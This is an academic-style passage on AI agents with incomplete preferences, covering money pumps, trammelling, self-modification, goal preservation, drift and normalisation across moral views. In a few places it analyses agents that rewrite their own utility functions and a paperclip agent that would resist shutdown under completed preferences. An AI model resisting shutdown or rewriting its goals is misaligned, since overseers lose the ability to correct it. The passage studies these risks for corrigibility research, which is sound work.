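Each gamble pseudodominates the one below it, and the fourth pseudodominates the first. For instance, the AI prefers gamble 1's outcome to gamble 2's if the coin lands heads, and has a preferential gap between their outcomes if it lands tails. An AI that always preferred the pseudodominant gamble would therefore have cyclic preferences. These would expose it to forcing money pumps, whereas its gaps alone do not.

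The AI could still miss A+ if it completed its preferences. An AI with a fixed weight of 0.6 would also keep A, because it values A at 6 and the swap at no more than 5.3. It would then miss A+ whenever the offer would have come. This happens because the AI is uncertain about the offer, and fixing the weight does not remove that uncertainty.

An AI that plans ahead can also get the gain from Wentworth and Lorell's randomised contract without changing its preferences. If it chooses a plan before it learns which situation it is in, it can adopt the contract's instructions because they have better expected scores. This assumes that the AI ranks gambles by their expected scores at every weight, and philosophers disagree about whether an agent with gaps in its preferences must do that.

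### Better chances without a better result

Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, sets out a case that the philosopher Caspar Hare devised, known as opaque sweetening. With the options from the budget example, it looks like this:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| L | A | B |
| L+ | B+ | A+ |
| L* | A+ | B+ |

L+ offers the same chances as L, but of better prizes. But if the coin lands heads, the choice was between A and B+, and if it lands tails, between B and A+. The AI has a gap between the prizes in both pairs, so it knows before the toss that it will not prefer what L+ gives it to what L would have given it.

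L* helps show why the AI should choose L+ anyway. L* is better than L however the coin lands, and it offers the same prizes as L+ with the same probabilities. If the AI does not care which side of the coin brings which prize, it should value L+ as highly as L*, so it should prefer L+ to L. Francis and Gustafsson defend this verdict under the name Stochastic Dominance. They start from the claim that reasoning by probabilities is appropriate at least where no gaps are involved, and extend it using transitivity and the sure-thing principle.

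Bales and colleagues take the other side. Their principle of Competitiveness, a weakened form of dominance, lets an agent choose an option if there is no state in which it would prefer the alternative's result, so the AI may choose L. Competitiveness conflicts with prospectism, a rival theory for agents with incomplete preferences, and they argue for keeping Competitiveness and rejecting prospectism.

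Lederman's example of Mira, who collects marbles and matchsticks and has no settled exchange rate between them, raises a difficulty for Competitiveness. She values each kind in proportion to its number and does not mind risk. In one gamble, she loses four matchsticks on heads and gains four on tails, for an average gain of zero. In another, she loses two marbles on heads and gains four on tails, for an average gain of one marble. She should prefer the second. But she cannot rank losing two marbles against losing four matchsticks, or gaining four marbles against gaining four matchsticks, so Competitiveness would permit either gamble. It therefore conflicts with an ordinary way of valuing gambles, even when each gamble involves only one kind of good.

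The dispute affects what the AI should think of the randomised contract, because the AI doesn't prefer the contract's result to the veto rule's in any situation. If it follows Competitiveness, it may ignore the contract. If it follows Stochastic Dominance, it must prefer the contract's chances, but it can get them with a plan, so neither principle gives it a reason to complete its preferences.

Lederman adds a harder puzzle, in which Mira is offered a coin toss. On heads she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles, and on tails she gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks. On average she gains one of each, which she would gladly accept if it were certain. Yet she prefers neither possible result to what she has now. Under a principle Lederman calls Negative Dominance, someone who prefers one gamble to another must prefer some possible result of the first to some possible result of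 the second, so Mira should not prefer the toss to keeping what she has.

Negative Dominance conflicts with Independence, the standard axiom that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, does not change how they rank. Write each result as (matchsticks, marbles), so that the toss yields (4, −2) or (−2, 4). The argument has three steps:

1. Equal chances of (4, 0) and (−4, 0) are worth nothing to Mira, and so are equal chances of (0, 4) and (0, −4). By Independence, equal chances of all four results are worth nothing too.
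2. Now add four marbles to (−4, 0) and four matchsticks to (0, −4). Mira must prefer this improved gamble, which offers equal chances of (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4) and (4, −4), to what she has.
3. Two of these results contain four marbles and average out at (−2, 4). The other two contain four matchsticks and average out at (4, −2). By Independence, the improved gamble is exactly as good as the toss, so Mira must prefer the toss as well.

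Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, generalises the conflict and proves that Negative Dominance and stochastic dominance are consistent if Independence is dropped. Any agent that ranks gambles by a set of utility functions satisfies Independence and would have to take the toss. If the marbles and matchsticks are replaced with units of the two moral views, the puzzle arises only when some admissible weights are below 1/3 and others are above 2/3. An AI that has narrowed its weights to between 0.4 and 0.6 already prefers both possible results of the toss.

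Lederman does not settle on an answer. Preferring the toss seems easier to explain if the gap comes from vagueness, because it could be definitely true that the toss is better but indefinite which of its results is better. Someone who thinks there is no fact about how the two goods compare cannot give that explanation. Since the puzzle does not arise for complete preferences, Lederman counts it as some, but not strong, evidence that rationality requires them.

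### Trammelling

Even a planner that suffers no losses might gradually lose its gaps in practice. Petersen discusses this worry under the name trammelling, where repeated choices shrink the set of options that an agent with gaps treats as permissible.

Petersen and Eric Chen argue that no trammelling occurs if the agent is aware of all the choices it might face, even if chance determines which of them arise. They distinguish what an agent may choose, what it must choose and what it does choose. Their example is a hungry, thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but it picked its direction arbitrarily and going to the water was just as permissible. Likewise, an AI that chooses a plan ending with B does not thereby make A+ impermissible. Later choices don't change this, because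 the plan already covered them. Petersen presents this as a conceptual argument, not a theorem.

Planning ahead doesn't cover choices that the AI never considered. Suppose the AI gives up A for B, expects no further choices, and is then unexpectedly offered A−. Petersen extends DSM to such cases by forbidding the agent to settle for anything worse than an option it knew it had before. Because the AI gave up A, it must now keep B, although it has no preference between B and A− and could otherwise have chosen either.

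Petersen proves several limits on this effect, all for problems without chance events. If the surprise reveals only new routes to outcomes the agent already knew about, no trammelling occurs. If new outcomes appear and the agent's preferences are transitive, it can still choose arbitrarily among unbeaten options that it cannot rank against one another. A stronger result applies if the options fall into classes where the agent can rank any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. The choice among the best options from each class then stays open, however many surprises occur.

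The stronger result fits the shutdown problem better than moral views. For Thornley's POST agents, each shutdown time forms a class. An AI with two moral views has no such classes, because it can rank an option at (12, 12) above both A and B but cannot rank A against B. Only the weaker guarantee, about options that nothing beats, applies to it, and a long series of surprises could leave few such options.

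### Does choosing a plan fill the gap?

Wentworth, replying to *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, objects that Petersen's definition of trammelling misses the problem. The agent somehow picks one of its permissible plans at the outset, then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Nobody could say beforehand which preferences those would be, but Wentworth thinks this doesn't help, because all the trammelling has happened at the first moment. Engineers who want an AI to leave its shutdown button alone care about what it does, not what else it might permissibly have done.

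Petersen answers that choosing a plan is like making any other single choice. An AI that picks B from A, A+ and B does not thereby prefer B to A+, because it might pick A+ if it faced the same choice again.

A third budget round can test both claims. The calculation is an illustration, although Petersen does discuss an agent that follows a path consistent with only one completion of its preferences. Suppose an AI with no exchange rate reaches (400, 400) after two rounds and has another $100 to spend, and a dollar now buys one unit on either view. The AI divides the money evenly and finishes with (450, 450).

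An AI with a fixed weight w on the human view gains w from each dollar it spends on people in the third round and 1 − w from each dollar it spends on animals. It would divide the money only if these were equal, so the even split fits only w = 1/2. The first two rounds fit any weight from 0.2 to 0.8, including 1/2, so an observer could not tell the planner from an AI that had always given the two views equal weight.

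If a dollar in the third round instead buys two human units or one animal unit, the same even split leads to (500, 450). That outcome fits only w = 1/3, the weight at which 2w = 1 − w.

In problems like these, where the AI can divide its money however it likes, every plan that survives the Caprice Rule also maximises the overall score at some weight. So within one such problem, Wentworth is right that the planner behaves like an AI with an exchange rate. This need not hold when the AI must choose between fixed packages. Given (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), an AI with no exchange rate may choose (4, 4), since neither of the others beats it on both views. But no weight ranks (4, 4) best, because it always scores 4 overall and one of the others always scores at least 5. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a rule that would forbid this choice, because it permits an option only if at least one of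 the agent's ways of valuing things ranks it best. Lederman finds the rule implausible, since it can exclude an option that is permissible against each of its rivals separately.

Taken together, the two even splits fit no single weight. At w = 1/2, all the money in the two-for-one round should go to people, and at w = 1/3, all the money in the one-for-one round should go to animals. A planner that meets these problems on separate occasions can therefore behave in a way that no fixed exchange rate explains. (A complete ranking that placed special value on keeping the two totals close together could produce both splits, so they do not prove that the planner has gaps.)

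But the AI has this freedom only if it plans for the two problems separately. Suppose it knows from the start that it will have both third rounds in addition to the first two. Splitting both evenly leads to (550, 500). Spending all of the one-for-one round on animals, and $80 of the two-for-one round on people and $20 on animals, leads to (560, 520). The Caprice Rule therefore rules out splitting both evenly, and any plan that survives will fit a single weight in all four rounds. As an AI plans more of its future as one problem, a single exchange rate will describe more of its behaviour.

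The same pressure can arise when only one of the third rounds will take place and the AI plans before it knows which. If the two rounds are equally likely, planning to split the money evenly in either one adds an expected (75, 50) to the AI's totals. Planning to spend everything on animals in the one-for-one round, and $80 on people and $20 on animals in the two-for-one round, adds an expected (80, 60). An AI that ranks gambles by expected scores must reject the even splits and apply one weight to both possibilities. An AI that accepts Negative Dominance cannot prefer the second plan to the even splits, because neither of its possible gains, (0, 100) and (160, 20), is better than either of theirs, (50, 50) and (100, 50). So whether an AI that plans for every contingency will look complete depends partly on whether it accepts Independence or Negative Dominance.

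An AI's preferences may have gaps even when all its planned behaviour fits a single weight. Suppose the AI plans to split the one-for-one round evenly, and then an unforeseen price change lets each dollar buy 1.1 human units. An AI that really gave the views equal weight would move the whole $100 to people, but this one may keep its even split.

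## Whether the agent would itself choose to fill its gaps

Whenever an AI that can rewrite itself makes a choice, it also has the option of replacing its preferences with a completion of them. It can judge this option like any other, by predicting what the rewritten AI would do and ranking the results by its current preferences. *Why Not Subagents?* predicts that an agent with gaps in its preferences will favour the change. But agents usually have a strong reason not to change their own goals, and the prediction would be doubtful if that reason also applied to filling gaps.

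### Why agents usually protect their goals

Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will have a basic drive to preserve its goals. An agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self is still pursuing it, so it will usually expect a change of goal to be a loss. An AI that prefers A+ to A would refuse a rewrite that reversed this preference, because the rewritten AI would take A when it could have had A+.

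Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this argument holds. At each step in their model, the agent chooses an action in the world and the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. It can always rewrite itself without penalty. How it uses this ability depends on how it evaluates the future.

| Agent | Utility function it applies to the future | Policy it expects to follow later | What it does |
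|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Either the present one or the new one | Gives itself a utility function that is always at its maximum |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | May rewrite itself or not, since it sees no difference |
| Realistic | Its present one | The new one | Makes only harmless changes |

Their example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface that lets it fix its own utility at 1. The hedonistic agent uses the bug, but the realistic agent does not, because it still judges the future by whether it wins and foresees that it would play worse chess with nothing left to gain.

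Everitt and colleagues prove that if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy the agent later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. Hibbard had shown in 2012 only that at least one optimal policy leaves itself unchanged. The newer theorem covers every optimal policy, including those that break ties arbitrarily. It applies only to situations the agent reaches, so a new policy might still act badly in circumstances that never arise.

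*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists three assumptions behind the result: the agent judges future scenarios by its current utility function, it can predict how a rewrite will change its behaviour, and the utility function does not itself favour rewriting. Some common learning algorithms violate one of the first two. An AI with moral views could violate the third if one of those views held that it is good in itself for an agent to have a settled opinion on how people and animals compare. Completing its preferences would then raise the score on that view, whatever the AI went on to buy.

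### Why the same reason does not protect gaps

Everitt and colleagues give their agent a single numerical utility function, so it either prefers one of two futures or values them exactly equally. Thornley concedes that without that assumption, the drive to preserve goals seems to give an agent no reason to preserve its gaps. He lists this among the unsolved problems of his proposal, which relies on gaps to keep AI systems willing to shut down.

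Suppose the AI has a gap between A and B and considers coming to prefer A. If it did, it would take A whenever it had to choose between them. It does not currently prefer B to A, so it foresees no choice that it would object to.

The point extends from one gap to all of them. Since a completion keeps all the AI's existing preferences, the rewritten AI will never pick an option when the present AI would prefer another on the list. (For an AI with no exchange rate, this rules out weights of exactly 0 and 1. At w = 1, the AI would no longer care whether it took (10, 0) or (10, 5), although it now prefers (10, 5).)

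*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) simulates an agent in a toy universe that refuses to create successors whose reward functions differ materially from its own. In several other cases, two courses of action are equally good, one of which creates a successor, and the agent may choose either. This does little damage when the agent has one utility function, because neither course is worse by its standards. A gap in an AI's preferences is more dangerous, because a rewrite that the AI has no present reason to refuse could decide whether every later budget goes to poor households or to farmed birds.

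None of this gives the AI a positive reason to complete its preferences. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* shows that an agent can avoid sure losses by planning, so it doesn't need to fill its gaps for that purpose. But as Thornley observes, filling them would also avoid those losses, and an agent with no reason to prefer planning might do that instead.

### Williamson's argument for keeping gaps

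Timothy Luke Williamson, a decision theorist at Columbia University, takes the opposite view. As Thornley describes the argument, agents with gaps will often prefer to keep them, because a new preference between two options also changes how the agent chooses among other options, and some of those choices look bad beforehand. A short version of the argument did not convince Thornley.

When outcomes are certain, the argument works against careless completion. Suppose the AI fills its gaps one at a time, without checking them against each other, and comes to prefer A to B and B to A+. It already prefers A+ to A, so its preferences now form a cycle. If it holds A+, it will trade A+ for B and then B for A, which its original preferences rank below A+. An AI that foresees this has a reason not to fill its gaps this way. But it has no such reason to refuse a single weight, because a weight fills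 all the gaps consistently and never leads the AI to choose a worse option from a list.

The argument is stronger when the choices involve gambles. Thornley expects that designers will train agents not to give anything up to shift probability between options that they do not rank, and he considers this necessary for acting even minimally sensibly under uncertainty. In his example, an ice-cream shop spins a wheel to pick the customer's flavour. A customer who has no preference between any of the flavours on the wheel has no reason to bribe the person who spins it.

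In the budget example, suppose the foundation will draw lots between A and B with equal chances. The AI can spend a little of the budget to rig the draw in favour of A, the programme for poor households. That raises A's chance to 0.9 but leaves slightly less for whichever programme is drawn, so the outcome is either A− = (9, 0) or B− = (0, 9).

| Draw | Expected scores | Overall at w = 0.4 | Overall at w = 0.6 |
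|---|---|---|---|
| Fair: A or B, 0.5 each | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 |
| Rigged: A− with 0.9, B− with 0.1 | (8.1, 0.9) | 3.78 | 5.22 |

An AI that follows Thornley's principle prefers the fair draw, but it would rig the draw if it completed its preferences at w = 0.6. The same problem arises at any fixed weight, because the AI would value some pair of currently unranked options unequally and would give up at least a little to make the better one more likely. So Williamson is right that an AI with this attitude to gambles has a reason to protect its gaps.

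An AI that ranks gambles by their expected scores at every admissible weight has no such reason to avoid becoming an AI that would rig the draw. It does not prefer the fair draw, because the rigged one does better at w = 0.6. This second attitude seems more natural for moral views. The rigged draw has a much higher expected human score, and a unanimity rule over expected scores cannot rank an option lower when one view ranks it higher.

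The argument is stronger for the shutdown problem, where Thornley's principle has its main use. In one of his examples, an agent cares only about making paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip with probability 0.9, and with probability 0.1 it runs for longer and makes three. If it resists, it makes one fewer paperclip in each case but the odds are reversed, so it makes none with probability 0.1 and two with probability 0.9. The agent with gaps allows shutdown, because that yields one more paperclip whenever shutdown comes. If it completed its preferences by counting paperclips regardless of shutdown time, it would resist, since resisting yields 1.8 on average and allowing yields 1.2. The agent can foresee this, and by its present preferences, completing them this way would make it choose badly.

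Thornley suggests a related defence as a possibility worth exploring. Completing its preferences will probably use some of the agent's resources, and a new preference between shutdown times cannot improve its results given any particular time. The agent therefore does worse given at least one shutdown time and no better given any other, which is enough for an agent trained on his principles to refuse. This defence does not apply directly to moral views, because an AI that adopts a weight may well do better on one of them.

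### What the budget rounds show

In the two budget rounds with changing prices, splitting the money evenly each time buys 250 units for people and 250 for animals, while any fixed weight on people strictly between 0.2 and 0.8 buys 400 of each. The AI would spend everything on people if the weight were above 0.8, and everything on animals if it were below 0.2. The table adds a third $100 round in which a dollar buys one unit of either kind. All the figures are illustrative.

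| How the AI spends | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Splits every round evenly | (250, 250) | (300, 300) |
| Plans the first two rounds, splits the third evenly | (400, 400) | (450, 450) |
| Fixed weight of 0.3 | (400, 400) | (400, 500) |
| Fixed weight of 0.7 | (400, 400) | (500, 400) |
| Fixed weight of 0.9 | (500, 0) | (600, 0) |

If the AI expects to go on splitting evenly, it should prefer to adopt a weight of 0.3 or 0.7, because either gives a higher score on both views. It doesn't need an opinion about the right exchange rate to have this preference. Any weight strictly between 0.2 and 0.8 beats even splitting on both views after two rounds. But a weight of 0.9 raises the human score to 500 and leaves the animal score at 0, so the AI has no preference between adopting it and continuing to split evenly.

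But an AI that foresees both rounds well enough to evaluate the rewrite can usually plan for them instead. The case for completing against even splitting therefore applies mainly to an AI that can change its preferences but cannot carry out a plan. Such an AI is conceivable. If Gustafsson is right that having made a plan gives an agent no reason to follow it, an AI might rewrite its preferences to bind itself because it would not keep a resolution. Even then, the rewrite is not the only remedy, since Petersen's sophisticated planners avoid the losses without binding themselves.

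Completing does no better than planning in the first two rounds, since both reach (400, 400). In the third round, completing with a weight of 0.3 puts all the money into animals and leads to (400, 500), while the planner splits the money evenly and reaches (450, 450). Completing therefore adds 50 to the animal score and takes 50 from the human score. The AI prefers neither result, so the gap in its preferences between the two views also leaves it unable to rank completing against planning.

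### Indifference to completing, and a gap about it

An AI that sees no reason to refuse completion may be in one of two conditions. The sweetening test from the simple choice between A and B also distinguishes these, because the AI will react differently to a small inducement in each.

After two rounds, the planner and an AI with a weight of 0.3 have the same totals. If no more rounds follow, the AI is indifferent between keeping its gaps and adopting the weight, so any difference in cost determines its choice. It keeps its gaps if rewriting uses up a dollar it could have spent on the programmes, and adopts the weight if the rewritten AI would save a dollar on computing.

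With the third round included, a small saving may not be enough to make the AI prefer completing its preferences. Suppose that completing at 0.3 frees an extra dollar in that round. The rewritten AI spends the dollar on animals, which gives (400, 501), and the AI still cannot rank that against (450, 450). For an AI with no exchange rate, no saving in the third round is large enough, because the rewritten AI would spend all of it on animals and the human score would stay at 400. But a dollar saved in round 2 buys four human units, so the rewritten AI would spend it on people. A saving of $12.50 in that round raises the result to (450, 500), and the AI prefers to complete.

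An AI needs less incentive to complete its preferences when it has narrowed the range of weights it might put on the human view. If that range is 0.4 to 0.6, the AI might adopt 0.45 instead of 0.3, which also leads to (400, 500). At w = 0.6, that result scores 440 and the planner's scores 450. An extra $25 in the third round closes this difference and puts the completed AI ahead at every lower weight.

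The barrier also depends on how the AI treats chance. Suppose an AI with no exchange rate could toss a fair coin between adopting 0.3 and adopting 0.7. The possible results are (400, 500) and (500, 400), so the expected scores are (450, 450), which is what the planner gets. If completing also frees $2 in the third round, the possible results become (400, 502) and (502, 400), and the expected scores rise to (451, 451). An AI that ranks gambles by expected scores must then prefer the toss, even though it would not prefer to adopt either weight outright. The randomised contract relies on the same effect. An AI that accepts Negative Dominance cannot prefer the toss, because it prefers neither possible result to (450, 450).

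### Are complete agents simpler or cheaper?

An agent might have reason to complete its preferences if doing so brought even small savings. Those who doubt that the gaps would last argue that for any capable agent with incomplete preferences, there could be an equally capable agent with complete ones, and that the complete agent would often be simpler. They argue that the first agent lacks only a rule for breaking ties, and that it makes little difference which rule it adopts, because any of them would turn it into an ordinary utility maximiser.

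The point about simplicity has some merit, since an AI with a fixed weight calculates one overall score for each option and takes the highest. An AI with weights from 0.4 to 0.6 needs two scores per option, and an AI with ten moral views and no rates between them needs ten. An AI with gaps may also have to remember what it has turned down, or keep to an earlier plan, to avoid losses over a sequence of choices.

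But the AI can get much of the saving without changing its preferences. Any weight strictly between 0.2 and 0.8 leads directly to (400, 400) in the two budget rounds, so the AI could use 0.5 to find a good plan and then discard it. It would still be free to divide the money in the third round as it likes. It must weigh whatever saving remains against the effort of rewriting its preferences, including checking that nothing else has changed. Either could be greater, and no general argument about simplicity settles which.

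The choice of tie-breaking rule matters a lot for moral views, contrary to the claim that it matters little. Agents that weight people and animals differently can all be ordinary utility maximisers and still reach very different outcomes. After two rounds, a weight of 0.1 on people leads to 0 for people and 500 for animals, a weight of 0.5 leads to 400 for each, and a weight of 0.9 leads to 500 for people and 0 for animals.

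The existence of a simpler agent also does not show that this AI would turn itself into one. Simplicity may well affect which preferences a training process or a designer produces. Once the AI has gaps in its preferences, though, simplicity matters only for the resources it saves. If the AI is unable to compare filling its gaps with leaving them, it may still be unable to compare them when filling the gaps saves a small amount of resources.

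### Drift

Even without a reason to complete its preferences, the AI might eventually do so. If it has no preference between keeping its gaps and filling them, both are permissible, and an AI that chooses arbitrarily in such cases will sometimes fill them. The chance may be small on any one occasion, but a long-lived system could face the choice many times.

If the AI completes its preferences with probability 0.01 at each opportunity, and completion is permanent, the probability that it still has gaps after n opportunities is 0.99 to the power n. This falls to about 0.5 after 69 opportunities and about 0.05 after 300, so the probability that the AI has completed its preferences by then is about 0.95. If the probability at each opportunity were 0.001 instead, the probability of completion within 300 opportunities would be about 0.26.

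It is reasonable to assume that the gaps stay filled, because goal preservation then gives the AI a reason to keep its new preferences. An AI with a weight of 0.3 values (400, 500) at 0.3 × 400 + 0.7 × 500 = 470, and values the planner's (450, 450) at 450. If it returned to its old preferences and then split the third round evenly, it would lose 20 points by its new standard. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues also applies to it now that it has a single utility function. The AI therefore drifts only toward filling its gaps. If it were instead as likely to reopen them as to close them, it would have them about half the time in the long run.

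The figure of 0.01 is arbitrary, and for some agents it is far too low. The agents in Thornley's proposal choose at random between options separated by a gap. If such an agent were equally likely to complete its preferences or not at each opportunity, the probability that it would do so within seven opportunities would be above 0.99. The probability also depends on how the AI counts its options. If it chooses at random among nine weights and the option of staying as it is, it completes its preferences nine times out of ten.

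The calculation also assumes that each decision is independent of the others. An AI might instead repeat its first decision at every later opportunity. If that first decision has a 0.01 chance of favouring completion, the chance of completion is still 0.01 after 300 opportunities. An AI that gives up its present condition only for one it prefers would never complete its preferences if there were a gap between completing them and staying as it is. An AI that plans ahead can decide at the start to leave its preferences alone. Its preferences give it no reason to reject this plan, but they do not require it.

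A cost of rewriting would stop the drift only where completing the preferences brings no gain on either view. This may be true of an AI with nothing left to spend, or of Thornley's agents if his defence succeeds. The cost would not stop an AI facing the third budget round. A rewrite that costs $5 in that round still leads to (400, 495), and the AI has no preference between that and (450, 450).

Mistakes can change an agent's goals too. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) concludes that alignment can deteriorate exponentially when an agent that optimises imperfectly modifies itself, but that inaccurate knowledge does not lead to future misalignment. An imperfect optimiser might therefore lose even its preference for A+ over A, which a perfect one would protect. Its gap between A and B is easier to lose, because the agent can fill it without making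 a mistake.

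## Filling gaps by adopting an exchange rate between moral views

An AI that wants to complete its preferences has to choose one completion. Many different weights would prevent the loss in the two budget rounds, so wanting to avoid that loss is not enough to determine which weight the AI should adopt. Philosophers who write about moral uncertainty (uncertainty about which moral theory is correct) have looked for a less arbitrary way to choose. Their leading proposal treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about the weather. For each option, the agent multiplies each theory's score by its credence in that theory (the probability it assigns to the theory being correct) and adds the results. The sum makes sense only if a point means the same thing on every theory. This literature is about human decision-makers, so applying it to an AI with preferential gaps is an inference.

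### Whether two theories share a unit

Multiplying every score on the animal view by 1,000 does not change how the view ranks options or gambles over them. If a theory consists only of its ranking, the size of its unit is a matter of notation, and it is meaningless to say that a point on one theory is worth two points on another. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) call this objection the arbitrary unit argument.

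It can be hard to set an exchange rate even between closely related theories. Utilitarianism adds up well-being, while prioritarianism gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. In the book's example, the prioritarian takes the square root of each person's years of life. Saving a 16-year-old who would live nine more years is then worth 25 − 16 = 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian. Saving a 64-year-old for nine more years is also worth 9 to the utilitarian, but only about 0.54 to the prioritarian. If we match the theories on the first rescue, one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units, and if we match them on the second, it equals about 16.5 (the book rounds this to 18). Neither theory gives a reason to choose one rescue over the other for the match.

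Where a natural comparison does exist, it can give one theory almost all the influence. Hedden compares total utilitarianism, which values the sum of happiness, with average utilitarianism, which values happiness per person. Suppose a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If a unit of total happiness counts as much as a unit of average happiness, the agent must adopt the policy unless it is more than 99.9999999916% confident in the average view. Hedden finds this crazy and argues that other ways of matching the two theories create the same problem for population increases of other sizes.

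Some philosophers conclude that no such comparisons are possible. MacAskill and his co-authors name Gracely, Gustafsson and Torpman as examples. In 2014, Gustafsson and Torpman defended a rule called My Favourite Theory, under which the agent follows the theory it has most credence in and so never has to make such comparisons. If the AI finds its two views equally likely, this rule permits whatever either view ranks first and leaves the gap open.

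MacAskill and colleagues reply that awkward cases prove at most that some pairs of theories are incomparable. Other pairs seem easy to compare, such as two forms of utilitarianism that agree about human welfare, one of which also counts animals. It seems obvious that saving a human life is worth the same on both, and that the second differs only in that more is at stake. The AI's two views fit this description, since the animal view counts people too. If both views measure gains to people in the same units, the natural exchange rate is one to one.

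It is harder to say what makes a comparison of this kind true. Ross and Sepielli suggested looking for a pair of options whose difference in value is the same on both theories and using that difference as a shared unit. The two rescues are a counterexample to the version Sepielli spelled out, because they yield two different units, and Sepielli later withdrew it. Tarsney looks for a category of reasons that two theories share, such as reasons to promote beauty, and presumes that those reasons are equally strong on both unless something explains a difference. MacAskill and colleagues object that a sceptic doubts exactly this presumption.

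Their own answer is a universal scale, which treats value as a quantity like mass that an object has in some absolute amount. If mass is absolute, it makes sense to imagine a world where everything is twice as heavy but all the ratios are the same. Similarly, one theory could be an amplified version of another, with the same ranking but twice as much value at stake in every choice. Their example of Thomas shows how amplification could matter to the AI. Thomas used to think human welfare was ten times as valuable as animal welfare, because people are rational as well as sentient, and now thinks the two are equally valuable. He may have decided that rationality adds nothing, which makes human welfare less valuable than he thought, or that animals are rational in the way that matters, which makes animal welfare more valuable. Both changes give the same ranking, but the second puts ten times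 as much value at stake.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, grants the scale for the sake of argument but replies that it only moves the arbitrariness to how the agent divides its credence between a theory and its amplified versions. The usual arguments for moral theories give no reason to favour any particular amplification. This is a serious problem for theories with little in common. It is less pressing for the AI as long as its views disagree only about who counts, but Thomas's case suggests that they may also disagree about why anyone counts.

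### Three methods and four programmes

An AI that finds no shared unit could construct one from how each view's scores are distributed. Suppose it gives its two views equal credence and must choose among four illustrative programmes. X = (10, 0) is the earlier cheap-poultry programme. Y = (1, 1000) improves conditions for very many birds and helps a few farm workers. M = (5, 50) does a little of each, and N = (0, 900) is a smaller reform that does nothing for the workers.

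Range normalisation stretches or shrinks each view's scores so that its best option scores 1 and its worst scores 0:

range score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

The method comes from Lockhart, who compared it to democratic voting, where each vote counts equally however strongly the voter feels. Variance normalisation gives each view's scores the same spread around their average:

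variance score = (score − mean score) / standard deviation

The third method leaves the scores unchanged and treats a human point and an animal point as equal. The table adds the two views' scores without halving them. It also omits subtracting the mean, which would lower every option's total by the same amount.

| Method | Animal points equal to one human point | X | Y | M | N | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
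| Range | 100 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.55 | 0.90 | Y |
| Variance | about 118 | 2.54 | 2.41 | 1.38 | 1.94 | X |
| One to one | 1 | 10 | 1,001 | 55 | 900 | Y |

Choosing X over Y gains 9 human points and gives up 1,000 animal points, so X is better only if a human point is worth more than about 111 animal points (1,000/9). Range normalisation puts the rate just below that figure, and variance normalisation puts it just above. At a one-to-one rate, Y is better by a factor of a hundred.

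MacAskill and colleagues argue for variance normalisation because it gives equally probable theories "equal say". Range normalisation uses only the extremes, which favours theories that put nearly every act at one extreme or the other. They imagine Sophie, who has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible act saves 10 billion lives and the worst condemns 10 billion people to agony. If we fix the range over all possible acts, a single lie becomes as bad on the first theory as the agony of 10 billion people is on the second. Sophie is then forbidden to lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, even if her credence in the ban falls to 0.000001%.

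They also give a geometric argument for equal variance. A theory that gave every option the same score would have no influence on any decision, so we can measure a theory's influence by how far its scores are from the nearest set of equal scores. For a fixed list of options, this distance increases with the standard deviation of the scores, so theories have equal influence only if their scores have equal variance. A second argument, which measures influence by how much a theory gains from a small increase in credence, leads to the same method.

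Giving each view equal say is a reasonable aim for an AI that wants to stay neutral between its views. But it is weak evidence about the exchange rate because, as Sepielli observed, theories cannot be treated unfairly in the way people can. MacAskill and colleagues accept this. They recommend variance normalisation for theories that have no common unit, but deny that it reveals how the theories really compare. One of their reasons is the case of Beth, who is certain that pleasure and accomplishment would be incomparable if both had value. A method that derives an exchange rate from the scores would force her to compare a theory that values only pleasure with one that values only accomplishment.

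### When the menu changes the rate

Both kinds of normalisation depend on which options are on the list. The next table adds Z = (0, −200), a harmful programme that nobody would choose, and keeps the scores of X and Y the same.

| Options | Rate and choice by range | Rate and choice by variance |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y, M, N | 100, Y | 118, X |
| N removed | 111, X and Y tie | 125, X |
| M removed | 100, Y | 100, Y |
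| Z added | 120, X | 129, X |
| X listed twice | 100, Y | 108, Y |

Y beats N and Z on both views, and no exchange rate ranks M first, so N, Z and M are not serious candidates. Yet removing M reverses the verdict under variance normalisation, and adding Z reverses it under range normalisation. Even more strangely, in the last row X loses to Y under variance normalisation when the AI counts two identical ways of running X as separate options. MacAskill and colleagues fix this by giving each option a size, so that two versions of X share the weight of one. This brings the exchange rate back to 118.

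They accept the other reversals, though without much confidence. A fixed rate would require a method that covers every conceivable option, and nobody can say where a given programme ranks among them all. Some theories also have no best conceivable option. Under total utilitarianism, adding another happy person always improves the world, so the theory's range is infinite. Its variance may be finite if the sizes of extreme options shrink fast enough, but Gustafsson, citing Pivato, complains that nobody has given an independent reason for assigning one set of sizes rather than another.

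An exchange rate that changes with the available options brings back the losses the AI wanted to avoid. In the first budget round, $100 buys up to 100 human units or up to 400 animal units. Range normalisation therefore treats 4 animal units as equal to 1 human unit, which is also the price ratio, so all ways of dividing the money tie. In the second round the ratio is reversed, and they tie again. An AI that normalises each round separately replaces its gaps with indifference, but it may still split the money evenly in each round and finish with (250, 250) when (400, 400) was available. Variance normalisation produces the same ties. If the AI's credence leans slightly towards the human view in round 1 and slightly towards the animal view in round 2, it buys the more expensive good each time and ends with (100, 100).

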